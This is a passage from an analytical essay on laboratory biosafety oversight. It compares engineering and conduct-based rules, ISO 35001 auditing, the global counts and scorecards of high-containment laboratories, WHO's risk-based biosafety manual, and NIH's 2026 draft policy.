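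Another possible explanation is that regulators emphasise engineering because they think it works better, as the hierarchy of controls implies. The two motives would often produce the same rule, so readers cannot infer the motive from the text of the rules. The Federal Select Agent Program's account of its BSL-4 policy does not settle the question either. In its *Policy Statement for BSL4 and ABSL4 Laboratory Verification* (2023), a presentation to laboratories, officials noted that a verification policy already existed for BSL-3 and saw a need for a similar one for BSL-4 that clearly set out what laboratories had to verify, maintain and document. Precedent and clarity evidently mattered, and both favour requirements that are easy to write down, but neither implies that officials thought conduct unimportant.

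Gillum and Vogel (2026) offer more direct support in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, which draws on a national survey of biosafety professionals, several workshops and a two-day meeting at Arizona State University in March 2026. They argue that federal officials and regulators work at a distance from the research and rely on standardised reports and checklists, which often miss how staff carry out a protocol and where they use workarounds. Institutions respond by focusing on showing compliance, and choose precautions they can defend under review over those that best fit the actual conditions.

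Timing is a large part of the problem. Oversight is concentrated at approval, inspection and the response to incidents, but significant risks often arise in between. Researchers repeat an experiment or scale it up, new people join, and equipment changes, all within the terms of the original approval. Many institutions have few ways to check that the work still matches what the committee approved. A yearly inspection of conduct would miss much of this. A yearly test would also miss a fan that broke the following week, but an alarm monitors the fan all year, and technique has no equivalent.

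The evidence in Gillum and Vogel's paper comes largely from biosafety professionals, who would gain influence if institutions followed the paper's advice to involve them earlier. It describes these professionals' experience of the system and does not compare accident rates under different kinds of oversight. Gillum and Vogel also blame many of the problems on rules that are ambiguous, too broad and constantly changing. A rule that specifies two exhaust filters is much less open to that complaint than one that requires a good safety culture, so part of their argument supports the measurable rules that critics distrust.

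### Why checkable rules are still worth having

Regulators can legitimately prefer a rule because compliance is easy to measure. A regulator that wants to close a laboratory or refuse it a licence needs evidence that will survive a challenge, such as a failed airflow test. An inspector's impression that staff seem careless usually won't. With checkable rules, regulators also treat laboratories more equally, because the results depend less on which inspector visits.

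These rules set a minimum standard, so a laboratory cannot open without a backup fan, even if its director is sure that the staff could manage without one. The second leak at Pirbright shows the benefit, because the drains that Merial's new licence required contained the virus. If the government had relied on a promise to communicate better instead, that leak might have reached the soil.

The main objection to minimum building requirements is that meeting them can become the goal. A laboratory with limited money will first fix whatever could lead to the loss of its registration, and its staff may regard the work as finished once every item is marked "yes". This is a reason to add checks on conduct while keeping the checks on fans. A regulator could ask for an unannounced drill, watch a procedure with harmless material or interview junior staff about what they do when something spills. These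 checks are all possible, though they take longer than reading a pressure log and their results are easier to dispute.

Inspectors sometimes find problems with conduct, and such findings contributed to CDC's decision to halt work at the Army's Fort Detrick institute in 2019. That case shows that existing rules can be enough to act on poor practice when the evidence is strong, but not how often inspectors miss poor practice.

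### What ISO 35001 makes auditable

ISO 35001, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2019, instead sets requirements for how an organisation identifies, controls and reviews its biorisks. Garbuglia and colleagues describe it as the first internationally recognised standard specifically for biorisk management. It uses the same cycle as general quality standards, in which an organisation plans its precautions, carries them out, checks whether they worked, and corrects what did not.

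An outside auditor can certify that a laboratory meets the standard, and asks mostly about management. For example, an organisation must record every incident in an internal register, whether the cause was human error or the building, and give each risk a score. It must also keep training its staff, tell them about incidents and changes in procedure, and monitor outside contractors, such as the firms that maintain its autoclaves or collect its waste.

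Several of these requirements address failures that a facility test would miss. The clause on managing change requires a laboratory that introduces a new microbe to review all its procedures, inform everyone and provide extra training where necessary. The clause on releasing biological material requires validated inactivation, which CDC's anthrax laboratory lacked in 2014. The standard also covers weak signals, such as repeated minor malfunctions in a device, because these can precede a major failure.

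Whether an audit assesses behaviour depends on what the auditor looks at. The table lists five of the standard's topics, as Garbuglia and colleagues describe them, with suggestions for what an auditor could read and what would be closer evidence of how people work.

| Topic in ISO 35001 | What the auditor can read | Closer evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Incident register (clause 6.4) | Recorded incidents and risk scores | Whether injuries known to the clinic also appear in the register |
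| Training (clause 7) | Courses, dates and exam results | Watching staff do the task |
| Managing change (clause 8.5) | A signed review and a notice to staff | Asking staff what changed, then watching them do it |
| Inactivation (clause 8.9) | A validated procedure | Growth tests on treated samples |
| Improvement, including reports of near misses (clause 10.1) | A reporting system and its figures | Private interviews about whether staff dare to use it |

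An audit confined to the middle column would examine only documents about behaviour, so a laboratory with excellent paperwork could pass it despite poor technique. The documents are still useful, because writing a review of a new microbe forces somebody to think about it, and a missing record can reveal that nobody did. An auditor would have had a good chance of noticing that CDC's anthrax laboratory had no approved plan for its experiment.

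The standard does require organisations to check that their corrective actions have worked, for instance by confirming that no further incidents occur. This check is weak when incidents are rare. Suppose a laboratory has one needlestick a year on average and introduces a new training course. If the course has no effect, the chance of a year without a needlestick is still e^(−1), or about 37%, and the chance of three such years in a row is about 5%. A lack of recorded incidents could also mean that staff had stopped reporting them.

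Near misses are more useful here because they are more common. Garbuglia and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting as one way to meet the requirement for continual improvement. An auditor has to interpret the numbers carefully, because a rise in reports may mean that staff trust the system more, and a manager who expects praise for a falling total has a reason to discourage reporting.

Garbuglia and colleagues recommend ISO 35001 because it covers so much, particularly training. Their review contains no new data and does not compare accidents at certified and uncertified laboratories. It is reasonable to recommend a standard for covering the right topics, but that does not show that certification makes laboratories safer.

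Certification would also leave some large differences between laboratories in place. For diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, Germany and Italy recommend BSL-4, the United States allows BSL-3, and Bulgaria and Serbia recommend BSL-2. Laboratories in all of these countries could meet the same management standard in very different buildings.

Few laboratories currently have much reason to seek certification, because national authorities generally do not require it before they allow a laboratory to operate. Garbuglia and colleagues report that several European countries have not yet adopted the standard widely, and that some have no accredited body to carry out the audit.

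## The worldwide growth of BSL-4 laboratories

More countries are building BSL-4 laboratories, including several that have never run one. These projects can test the complaint about buildings. A government or donor pays for construction once, but somebody has to pay for staff and maintenance for as long as the laboratory operates.

### What Global BioLabs counted

The best-known count comes from Global BioLabs, a project that researchers at King's College London and George Mason University launched in May 2021. They initially found 59 BSL-4 laboratories in 23 countries. By the beginning of 2023, the total had reached 69 in 27 countries, according to the *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (King's College London, 2023). Both figures include laboratories not yet built. Of the 69, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

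The researchers began with earlier lists, then searched laboratories' websites, the scientific literature and the internet. They asked the laboratories to confirm and complete the details, and an international group of experts reviewed the results. Because countries define maximum containment differently, the researchers used the criteria in WHO's biosafety manual.

The table shows where the laboratories are. Its last column covers "BSL-3 plus" laboratories, which add precautions to the ordinary BSL-3 requirements.

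| Region | BSL-4, operating | BSL-4, planned or under construction | BSL-3 plus, all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 24 | 2 | 21 |
| North America | 12 | 3 | 19 |
| Asia | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Oceania | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| South America | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 18 | 57 |

The number of BSL-4 laboratories grew steadily after the anthrax letters of 2001 and the SARS outbreak of 2003, and COVID-19 prompted more construction. Between the start of the pandemic and early 2023, nine countries announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories. India planned four of them, in addition to the two it already had. Five of the nine countries had no BSL-4 laboratory before.

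The Japan Times (2023) compared the total of 69 with 25 about a decade earlier. If the earlier figure covered only working laboratories, it should be compared with the 51 in operation, which would mean the number had roughly doubled rather than nearly tripled.

Global BioLabs could establish the type of containment for 49 laboratories. Of these, 41 used positive-pressure suits, seven used only sealed cabinets, and one used both. Most BSL-4 laboratories therefore need staff who have practised working in suits, and a country building its first one may have nobody with that experience.

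The number of laboratories is a poor guide to how much work goes on in them. About half of those with known floor space had less than 200 square metres, roughly the size of a tennis court. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had 3,000 square metres, the most in the world according to King's College London's *Fifty nine labs around world handle the deadliest pathogens* (2021). *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* puts the combined containment area of the European Union's eight BSL-4 laboratories in 2013 at about 1,800 square metres.

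About three-quarters of the laboratories with a known location were in urban areas, which Global BioLabs defined as having more than 50,000 people within 2.5 miles. A pathogen that escaped there could reach more people.

### Why other totals differ

A newer mapping study gives much higher numbers. Garbuglia and colleagues report that Muluneh and colleagues (2025), in the *Journal of Public Health*, identified 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries. Garbuglia and colleagues also cite a WHO figure of only 43 BSL-4 laboratories.

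New construction is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Global BioLabs' count of 69 and the 110 reported by Muluneh and colleagues, since Global BioLabs' total rose by only ten in about two years. Much of the gap seems to come from WHO's European Region, where Muluneh and colleagues place 46% of their BSL-4 laboratories, or about 51. Global BioLabs lists 26 in Europe and one planned in Kazakhstan, which WHO counts as part of that region. The difference of about 24 is more than half of the total gap of 41. The two counts therefore differ most over a region with many established laboratories, not over the new projects in Asia.

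Counts of BSL-4 laboratories may differ because researchers count different units. The eight EU laboratories of 2013 contained at least 20 subunits, so a researcher could count either eight or at least 20. Researchers may also disagree about what qualifies as BSL-4. Garbuglia and colleagues write that Kyrgyzstan established a BSL-4 laboratory with Canadian support, but Global BioLabs does not list Kyrgyzstan among its 27 countries.

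Counts of American BSL-4 laboratories from 2007 and 2008 vary greatly depending on what they include. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12, including three under construction and two unconfirmed. Gronvall and colleagues counted 11, including four under construction. Without the unfinished and unconfirmed laboratories, both totals are seven. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) counted five in 2008.

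A year earlier, however, GAO had described a much larger programme. According to *Oversight Without Obstruction*, it reported two BSL-4 laboratories before 1990, three more built by 2000, and ten since built, started or planned, for a total of 15. Garbuglia and colleagues find these discrepancies worrying because laboratories should report regularly on the dangerous agents they hold. But the counts differ mostly because some include unfinished laboratories, so the discrepancies do not show that officials had lost track of working ones.

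Governments already exchange some of this information. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, they are supposed to declare their BSL-4 laboratories to one another every year. Of the 27 countries in the Global BioLabs report, nine made their declarations public, 16 kept them private and two submitted none. Outside researchers therefore have to piece together information that many governments could publish. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* calls for an international institution mandated to register and track these laboratories.

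BSL-3 laboratories are harder to count because there are many more of them and no comprehensive list exists. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, used scientific publications to find them. According to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, this method found them in 57 countries, compared with 149 in the study by Muluneh and colleagues. CSET acknowledges that its method misses many laboratories that diagnose disease, because their staff are less likely to publish.

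Any total also goes out of date quickly. In early 2023, Global BioLabs listed only one BSL-4 laboratory in South America, a planned one in Brazil. RAND's *The Pandemic Accord's Dangerous Blind Spot* (2025) includes a September 2023 photograph of a laboratory in Buenos Aires, captioned as Latin America's first at Level 4.

### What the national scorecards measure

Global BioLabs also grades the 27 countries that have or plan a BSL-4 laboratory. Its scorecards cover biosafety (preventing accidents), biosecurity (preventing theft and deliberate misuse), and oversight of dual-use research (legitimate work whose results could be used to cause harm). The table shows how many countries King's College London placed in each band.

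| Area | Points available | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety | 20 | 21 | 2 | 4 |
| Biosecurity | 18 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Dual-use research | 10 | 1 | 2 | 24 |
| Overall | 48 | 7 | 15 | 5 |

Canada scored highest, with 46 points, followed by the United States with 42. India and the Philippines, which both planned new BSL-4 laboratories, had 11 each, and Saudi Arabia had three. The project's headline in 2021 was that only a quarter scored high on safety. The 2023 scorecards were new, so comparing the two results does not show whether safety improved.

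Most points depend on whether a country has a relevant law, regulation or other statutory measure. Guidance documents and voluntary guidelines earn nothing. Under biosafety, a country gets one point each for rules covering training, physical and engineering controls, and good microbiological practice, and two points for having a national biosafety association. The training point does not depend on how long staff train or whether anyone tests them, so a brief legal requirement could earn as much as a detailed one.

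Twenty-two countries had rules on physical and engineering controls, 20 had rules on training, and 20 had rules on good microbiological practice. This is mild evidence that countries do not neglect conduct when they regulate buildings. However, these counts do not measure how detailed the rules are, and the American inspection lists go into far more detail about buildings than about conduct.

The Czech Republic and Switzerland were the only two countries with a point for engineering controls but none for training. King's College London cautions that the scores do not measure how rigorously a country implements its rules or whether laboratories comply. The scores also leave out laboratories' own policies that are stricter than national law, so the missing point does not show that BSL-4 staff in Switzerland are untrained.

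To get some idea of whether governments could enforce their rules, the researchers ranked the same 27 countries on governance and political stability, using indexes from the World Bank and other organisations. Twelve of the 51 operating BSL-4 laboratories (24%) were in countries below the 50th percentile for governance, compared with ten of the 18 planned or under construction (56%). The percentiles only compare these countries with one another. Without India's four planned laboratories, the 56% would fall to 43% (six of 14).

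Like the scorecards, the counts are limited mainly to what outsiders can find out. A laboratory's website may give its size, owner and opening date, but outsiders cannot see whether staff recap needles or report spills. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* provides rare evidence of practices inside laboratories. Its results suggest that the European laboratories it surveyed met the requirements for standard working practices and handling infectious material particularly well. However, the survey covered only Europe, and most of the new BSL-4 laboratories are planned for Asia.

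### BSL-3 plus

Some research seems too risky for an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory but not risky enough to require BSL-4. The usual example is highly pathogenic avian influenza, the pathogen that BSL-3 plus laboratories study most. Scientists have also used these laboratories to reconstruct the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic and to run experiments that make viruses more virulent or easier to transmit.

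The extra precautions at BSL-3 plus laboratories vary. Some concern people, such as additional training, more rigorous emergency plans, better respirators, or a change of clothes and a shower on the way out. Others are building features, such as HEPA filters on the exhaust, a pass-through autoclave or a system for treating liquid waste. One laboratory could add only training and respirators, and another only filters and waste treatment, and both could call themselves BSL-3 plus, so a regulator or neighbour cannot tell from the label which kind of protection a laboratory has added.

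Global BioLabs found 57 laboratories that described themselves as BSL-3 plus. About 80% of them are in urban areas, a slightly higher share than for BSL-4 laboratories. It found very limited national guidance on what the term means, no international guidance, and little or no research showing that the added precautions are adequate for the riskier work. The treaty declarations do not require governments to list BSL-3 plus laboratories as a category.

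The lack of a definition of BSL-3 plus matters most for work with viruses that could cause a pandemic. An inspector can at least compare a BSL-4 building with a published list of features, but there is no agreed minimum for a BSL-3 plus laboratory, though the laboratory may have a good reason for each precaution it has chosen. King's College London recommends that WHO develop criteria and that laboratories doing high-consequence work adopt ISO 35001.

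### Whether staff and upkeep kept pace

A high-containment laboratory is expensive even when nobody is using it for research, because its fans have to keep running and its filters and seals wear out. In 2013, *Biosafety Level-4 Laboratories in Europe* described the long-term sustainability of the existing laboratories as the most urgent issue, so upkeep was evidently a worry in wealthy countries too. At least four more laboratories were then planned or under construction in the Netherlands, Italy and Germany.

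The problem can be worse where a foreign donor pays for the building. China helped Sierra Leone build its first permanent BSL-3 laboratory in 2015, in response to Ebola, and the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported a high-containment laboratory in Kazakhstan. Garbuglia and colleagues warn that limited money and weak oversight could leave such laboratories below minimum standards, for example with poor ventilation or lax procedures. They also report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a BSL-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements. The danger is plausible, but their review does not compare accident rates or maintenance records at donor-funded laboratories with those elsewhere.

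Donors sometimes continue to support laboratories after construction. According to CSET, the US Agency for International Development supported BSL-3 reference laboratories in many countries and helped maintain their safety. Those in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia diagnosed tuberculosis and trained staff. But a laboratory that relies on a donor for upkeep is vulnerable if the donor's priorities change.

The Science for Africa Foundation argues in *Protect global health security Africa needs more pathogen research labs* that more BSL-3 laboratories would help African countries detect and respond to outbreaks, but it also points to gaps in staffing, financing, spare parts and audits. Maehira and Spencer (2019) note in *Harmonization of Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards for High-Containment Facilities* that few experts are available to such laboratories in low- and middle-income countries.

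A country that needs high containment only during an outbreak may not have to build a permanent laboratory. The National Academies' *Requirements for and Challenges Associated with BSL-4 Labs* describes an international network of 25 BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories in 18 countries. The network can send portable glove-box laboratories to an outbreak in standard commercial crates. These portable laboratories need trained operators and could not replace a permanent laboratory for long-term research.

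Training enough people takes time because new BSL-4 staff learn under experienced ones. Le Duc and colleagues wrote in 2008 that expansion in the United States had already led to public concern and congressional inquiries about BSL-4 workers' qualifications. Boston University requires at least 100 supervised hours. If a new laboratory with the same minimum hired 20 people with no BSL-4 experience, and each mentor could supervise one of them for four hours a day, training them would take roughly 20 × 100 / 4 = 500 mentor-days. Two mentors would need 250 working days, or about a year, and longer if anyone left. A country building its first BSL-4 laboratory has no such mentors, so it has to bring them in or send its staff abroad.

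The number of high-containment laboratories in India grew rapidly as several government departments built BSL-3 laboratories for their own purposes. According to *A framework for evaluating biosafety and biosecurity in national network*, staff capabilities varied between them, which added to safety concerns. India has since set up a national network, and two leading institutes in Pune and Bhopal have trained staff from 22 of its laboratories to test samples from people, animals and the environment. Global BioLabs gave India no point for training in 2023 because it found no applicable national rule. The network's training could make the laboratories safer without changing that score.

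In January 2018 the US embassy in Beijing reported in a cable that the new BSL-4 laboratory in Wuhan also had a serious shortage of the trained technicians and investigators it needed to operate safely. The diplomats attributed this account to scientists at the institute, not to an inspection. The shortage is compatible with the training programme that Xia and colleagues describe, since a laboratory can train people well and still have too few of them.

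Yuan Zhiming, who directed the Wuhan laboratory and co-wrote that description, reported in a 2019 article that China's high-level laboratories generally neglected maintenance costs and that several lacked the money for routine but vital operations. He wrote that most had no specialised biosafety managers or engineers and that part-time researchers did some of the skilled work, which made it harder to notice faults in the building and equipment early. Yuan did not measure how often such faults occurred, but he had run a BSL-4 laboratory and had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problems.

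His account supports only part of the critics' argument, that governments find it easier to pay for construction than for people. Some of the missing people were engineers, whose job was to keep the building working, and moving money from maintenance to training in laboratory technique would not have solved that problem.

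## Replacing fixed levels with local risk assessment

A country that struggles to staff and maintain high-containment laboratories might be better off if it needed fewer of them. Laboratories could do much of their diagnostic work with simpler precautions if they chose precautions to suit the procedure instead of assigning each microbe to a fixed level. *Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* (Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, 2018) proposed this approach as the new basis for WHO's biosafety manual. Kazunobu Kojima of WHO coordinated the new edition, and his six co-authors were its scientific contributors. Their article is therefore a good guide to the reasoning behind the manual, but not an independent assessment of it.

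### The argument against fixed levels

Risk groups and biosafety levels both run from 1 to 4, and many laboratories came to assume that a Risk Group 3 microbe had to be handled in a BSL-3 laboratory. WHO had meant each country to set its own risk groups, because a microbe that already circulates in one population may be new to another. According to Kojima and colleagues, many people applied the groups internationally and did not routinely assess the risks of the actual work. Laboratories typically handled Ebola virus only in high containment, whatever they were doing with it. This practice may have led countries to build more of these expensive facilities than they needed.

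This first premise is sound, but it is a complaint about how people used the levels, not about the levels themselves. CDC and NIH also tell laboratories to treat the recommended level as a starting point. But technology had made the habit more wasteful. WHO published its first manual in 1983, the year the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) was invented. PCR is a test that copies a microbe's genetic material until there is enough to detect. Older tests often required growing the microbe first, so technicians handled far more of it.

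Kojima and colleagues next argue that, at the higher levels, complicated ventilation, waste treatment and building automation tend to take precedence over risk assessment and training. They give no figures for spending or training time. The American inspection lists fit their description, but Yuan's account suggests that Chinese laboratories are short of money for engineering upkeep as well as for people.

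Kojima and colleagues' third premise is that human factors caused most laboratory-acquired infections in a recent review. The review, by Wurtz and colleagues (2016), surveyed BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, so it is more relevant to high containment than the larger counts dominated by *Salmonella*. But Kojima and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the best-engineered laboratory is "only as good as its least competent worker". An exhaust filter protects the neighbours even when a worker is careless, and accident records leave out the exposures it prevents.

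The fourth premise is that there is no evidence that complex containment facilities make work safer for routine diagnosis, or for research without high concentrations or large volumes of infectious material. It does not extend to large cultures of dangerous viruses. Even within those limits, the lack of evidence is weak support for the argument, because few researchers have looked for any. Pandora Report's *Federal funding for biosafety research is critically needed* (2024) likewise says that underinvestment has left biosafety in the United States short of data.

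The cost of these facilities is much better established than their benefit for routine work, so a poor country can reasonably ask for evidence of that benefit before paying for one. Kojima and colleagues add that a complex facility can take money from a country's ordinary laboratories and leave them more vulnerable to accidents. A new BSL-3 laboratory could therefore make a country's laboratories less safe overall, even if it had no accidents itself.

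### How WHO's fourth edition works

Under WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), a laboratory gathers information about the planned work, evaluates the risk, plans how to control it, puts the controls in place and reviews the results. Risk depends on how likely it is that somebody is exposed or the microbe escapes, and on how severe the consequences would be.

Sharps, procedures that create aerosols and an unreliable electricity supply make exposure or release more likely. The consequences are worse if the microbe spreads easily or has no treatment. A small infectious dose also makes the consequences worse, but it does not make a spill more likely. A high concentration or large volume of the microbe increases both the likelihood of exposure or release and the severity of the consequences.

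WHO illustrates the evaluation with a grid of likelihood (unlikely, possible or likely) against consequences (negligible, moderate or severe). An unlikely incident with negligible consequences is a very low risk. Each step up on either scale raises the risk by one grade, through low, medium and high, to very high for a likely incident with severe consequences.

The grid gives an unlikely disaster the same grade, medium, as a likely incident that does almost no harm. This grading would be a poor guide for a virus that could start a pandemic. WHO presents the grid as a simplified example and says that professional judgement must remain a critical part of ranking risks.

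Every laboratory applies a set of core requirements, including good technique, training, protective clothing, handwashing basins, washable surfaces, restricted access and treatment of waste. WHO calls good technique the most essential of them. Negative pressure and safety cabinets are not among the core requirements, which WHO expects to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work. ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) reports that the requirements were assembled from best and minimal practices already in the manual's third edition.

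If the core requirements leave too much risk, the laboratory adds "heightened control measures" that address the source of that risk. For example, if the only problem is one procedure that creates aerosols, a laboratory could add a biological safety cabinet without building the double doors and ducted airflow of BSL-3. The laboratory then estimates the remaining risk and decides whether to add more controls, go ahead or abandon the work.

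WHO cautions that engineering controls are not always preferable to protective equipment, which departs from a strict reading of the hierarchy of controls. It also suggests that a simpler Class I cabinet may be more sustainable than a Class II cabinet where the culture itself does not need protection, because the Class II cabinet's position or the room's ventilation can easily disturb its complicated airflow.

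### How staff competence changes the assessment

A laboratory assesses the competence of its staff as well as the properties of the microbe. WHO expects competence, including the ability to follow established procedures, to have the greatest influence on the likelihood of an incident. The assessment also covers cleaners and maintenance workers, who need training before they work near a microbe.

On WHO's grid, a task with moderate consequences is a medium risk if an incident is possible and a high risk if one is likely. Inexperienced staff make an incident more likely, so their laboratory might need a cabinet or closer supervision for a task that another laboratory does without either. A change of personnel also calls for a new risk assessment. For work that needs heightened controls, WHO recommends a period of mentorship, and the laboratory must assess and document each person's competence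 before they work unsupervised.

Local risk assessment gives training a more direct role than a fixed level does, since a fixed level requires proficient staff but prescribes the same building however skilled they are. However, a laboratory assesses its own staff, and a director who is short of money has a reason to overrate them. Experienced workers also still make mistakes, so their skill is a poor reason to remove a barrier. WHO lists low competence as a reason for concern but does not suggest that high competence exempts anyone from the core requirements.

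### The same virus in two procedures

The table gives WHO's examples. In every row except the last, the microbe infects people at a low dose, spreads by aerosol and responds to available treatments.

| Procedure | Initial risk | Suggested controls | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR on an inactivated sputum sample | Very low (unlikely, negligible) | Core requirements | Very low |
| Preparing a sputum smear and examining it under a microscope | Low (unlikely, moderate) | Core requirements | Very low |
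| Culture on solid medium to test for antibiotic sensitivity | Medium (possible, moderate) | Core requirements and respirators | Low |
| Culture of less than 50 millilitres to identify a strain | High (likely, moderate) | Core requirements and a cabinet | Low to medium |
| Culture of more than 10 litres to infect animals by aerosol | High (possible, severe) | Core requirements, a cabinet and respirators | Medium |
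| Similar work with a globally eradicated microbe | Very high (likely, severe) | Maximum containment | Medium |

Suppose the microbe is a respiratory virus, and one laboratory runs a PCR test on a patient's sample while another grows the virus in bulk. The numbers here are illustrative. The sample is one millilitre and contains a million infectious units. The first laboratory inactivates it with a method that leaves one unit in a million infectious, so about one remains in the whole sample. If a technician splashes a microlitre (a thousandth of a millilitre), the splash has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing infectious virus.

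The second laboratory has 10 litres of culture with ten million infectious units per millilitre, or 100 billion in total. A microlitre contains 10,000 infectious units, so a splash of the same size is very likely to deliver an infectious dose, and a larger spill could expose everyone in the room. If the laboratories went by the risk group alone, both would work at the same biosafety level. Judging by WHO's examples, the first needs only the core requirements, while the second also needs a cabinet and respirators.

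The PCR test's low risk grade depends on the inactivation working. If the treatment failed completely, the technician's splash would contain about 1,000 infectious units, and few other precautions would be in place. WHO therefore requires laboratories to validate the method, which CDC's anthrax laboratory failed to do in 2014. Inactivating the sample also involves handling it while it is still live, and that step needs its own assessment.

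The suggested controls for the bulk culture look weak. A respirator protects only its wearer, and a cabinet captures only aerosol released inside it. If a flask broke on the floor, none of the controls in that row of the table would keep the aerosol in the room. Inward airflow would help, as would filtered exhaust, which WHO lists among its optional heightened measures. But the laboratory would have to recognise that it needed them, whereas inward airflow would be compulsory at BSL-3.

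Precautions for handling the virus that causes COVID-19 varied greatly with the task. People widely carried out rapid tests outside laboratories, while isolating the live virus required heightened controls (WHO, 2021). Requiring high containment for every test would have made mass testing impossible.

### What stays fixed at maximum containment

WHO reserves maximum containment, its new name for BSL-4, for work that combines a high likelihood of exposure with microbes that have the most severe consequences. A dangerous microbe is not enough by itself, and WHO notes that a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

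WHO leaves much less to local judgement in maximum-containment laboratories. It keeps most of the BSL-4 requirements, including double exhaust filters and supervised training, and forbids anyone to work alone.

The laboratory can still use its assessment to decide some details, such as how often to test suits and whether to install containment drains. However, WHO expects detailed national laws to apply as well, and says that planning these measures requires experienced international experts and normally the government. The fourth edition therefore mainly reduces the amount of work that has to take place in BSL-4 buildings, and does little to address the criticism that BSL-4 rules overspecify the building.

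### Expertise, inspection and cheap choices

Local assessment requires expertise that many laboratories lack. A fixed level gives staff a list to follow, while under WHO's method they must judge how much aerosol a procedure creates, how often the power will fail and how well a control works, often without good data. Not every government can correct the mistakes staff make. Garbuglia and colleagues report that in 2008 only two of 11 Asian countries with BSL-3 laboratories had general biosafety regulations backed by written laboratory policies. King's College London found that the boom in BSL-4 construction had not so far come with stronger oversight.

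Kojima and colleagues can reply that complex buildings need scarce expertise too. A country without trained ventilation engineers may be unable to keep a BSL-3 laboratory's airflow working, even if its design followed the rules. WHO also refers laboratories to assessment templates, tells them to be cautious with unknown samples and suggests sending high-risk work to a better-equipped laboratory. This reply is convincing for routine diagnosis, because a national institute could assess a few standard tests and share the results. It is less convincing for research, where procedures change often and a mistake may have worse consequences.

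Inspectors also lose a fixed standard to check against. An inspector can count doors if the rules require two, but if the laboratory has decided that one is enough, the inspector has to judge its reasoning, and two competent people may disagree about whether an accident is "possible" or "likely". WHO tries to limit this problem by asking for standardised, documented assessments that other people can repeat. It also tells laboratories to comply with national regulations first, so a government can adopt the method and still require two doors.

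Kojima and colleagues would prefer governments to put specific precautions in guidelines or standards, which are more flexible than legislation. Flexibility helps when new evidence shows that a precaution is unnecessary, but a regulator may find a guideline hard to enforce.

Laboratories can also use their discretion to justify spending less on safety. WHO lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable, subject to national law. A laboratory pays the full price of an exhaust filter but bears only part of the harm if a virus escapes, so it may accept more risk than its neighbours would. WHO says that acceptable risk "must not be raised unnecessarily" to avoid spending money, and that work should not proceed without the necessary resources. It also advises laboratories to consider the local community's view of the risk. These instructions are sensible, but WHO cannot enforce them.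 In a country without an effective regulator, compliance is up to the organisation that would save money by ignoring them.

### Uniform standards and an international auditor

Garbuglia and colleagues worry more about inconsistency than about rigid rules. They point to diagnostic work on Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus, for which national recommendations range from BSL-2 in Turkey to BSL-4 in Sweden.

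WHO's method could justify some of these differences. The virus already circulates in Turkey and Bulgaria, so an escape there might add less danger than one in Sweden. Inactivating the samples would also reduce the precautions a test needs. But a technician in Ankara needs as much protection from a splash of infected blood as one in Stockholm. Garbuglia and colleagues do not say whether any country reached its recommendation through a careful assessment.

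Garbuglia and colleagues suggest an independent international body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, to bring more consistency. It would have experts in engineering and security as well as microbiology, and would examine how well buildings could withstand damage and what work laboratories were doing. Certifiers can't fully assess either now. However, governments would have to let the auditors in, and many keep even their treaty declarations about BSL-4 laboratories private.

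The two proposals are partly compatible. Garbuglia and colleagues agree that the biosafety level should depend on an assessment of the procedure, and an international auditor could check how well a laboratory had done that assessment. The proposals differ mainly on how much every laboratory should have in common.

Even a uniform building standard would have to allow for local conditions. Garbuglia and colleagues point to the Wuhan laboratory, which says its building can withstand a magnitude 7 earthquake, and to one in Galveston, Texas, built to resist a severe hurricane. A laboratory far from any fault or coast does not need the same structure. A sensible standard could set a maximum chance of failure and let local engineers decide how to stay below it.

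The case for uniform rules is strongest at maximum containment, where an escape could harm people in other countries who had no say in the local assessment. There are also few enough of these laboratories for an international body to inspect. Local judgement is easier to defend for ordinary diagnostic tests, provided that the core requirements remain compulsory, because most of the risk falls on the laboratory's own staff and expensive uniform requirements could leave patients without a test.

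### How far national rules have followed

WHO's manual is guidance, and by October 2026 national rules had followed it only in part. According to WHO, governments commonly regulate by type of work, by a list of microbes or by risk group. Many countries combine these approaches. China added detail to its 2004 laboratory regulations between 2016 and 2018, especially on staff safety, but those changes came before WHO's fourth edition.

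In the United States, CDC and NIH still organise their joint manual by biosafety level. NIH (2025) intended its Biosafety Modernization Initiative to keep oversight up to date with science. In slides for a later listening session, NIH (2026) listed a "risk-based biosafety framework" as its first goal, so that institutions could allocate resources effectively. This goal is close to what Kojima and colleagues wanted.

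NIH released a draft policy on 19 August 2026. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the draft would extend NIH's guidelines from recombinant and synthetic genetic material to all biohazards, remove unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research, and strengthen the role of institutional biosafety committees. The details could still change, since the comment period runs until 19 October and NIH plans to publish the final policy in the autumn.

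The draft would keep biosafety levels. The proposed incident-reporting requirements in NIH's *Draft Policy Table of Changes* (2026) still refer to BSL-2, BSL-3 and BSL-4. CITI Program, a research training provider, says the draft would introduce risk-based categories of review. These categories could save a committee time on low-risk projects, but they would not by themselves let a laboratory choose its own containment.

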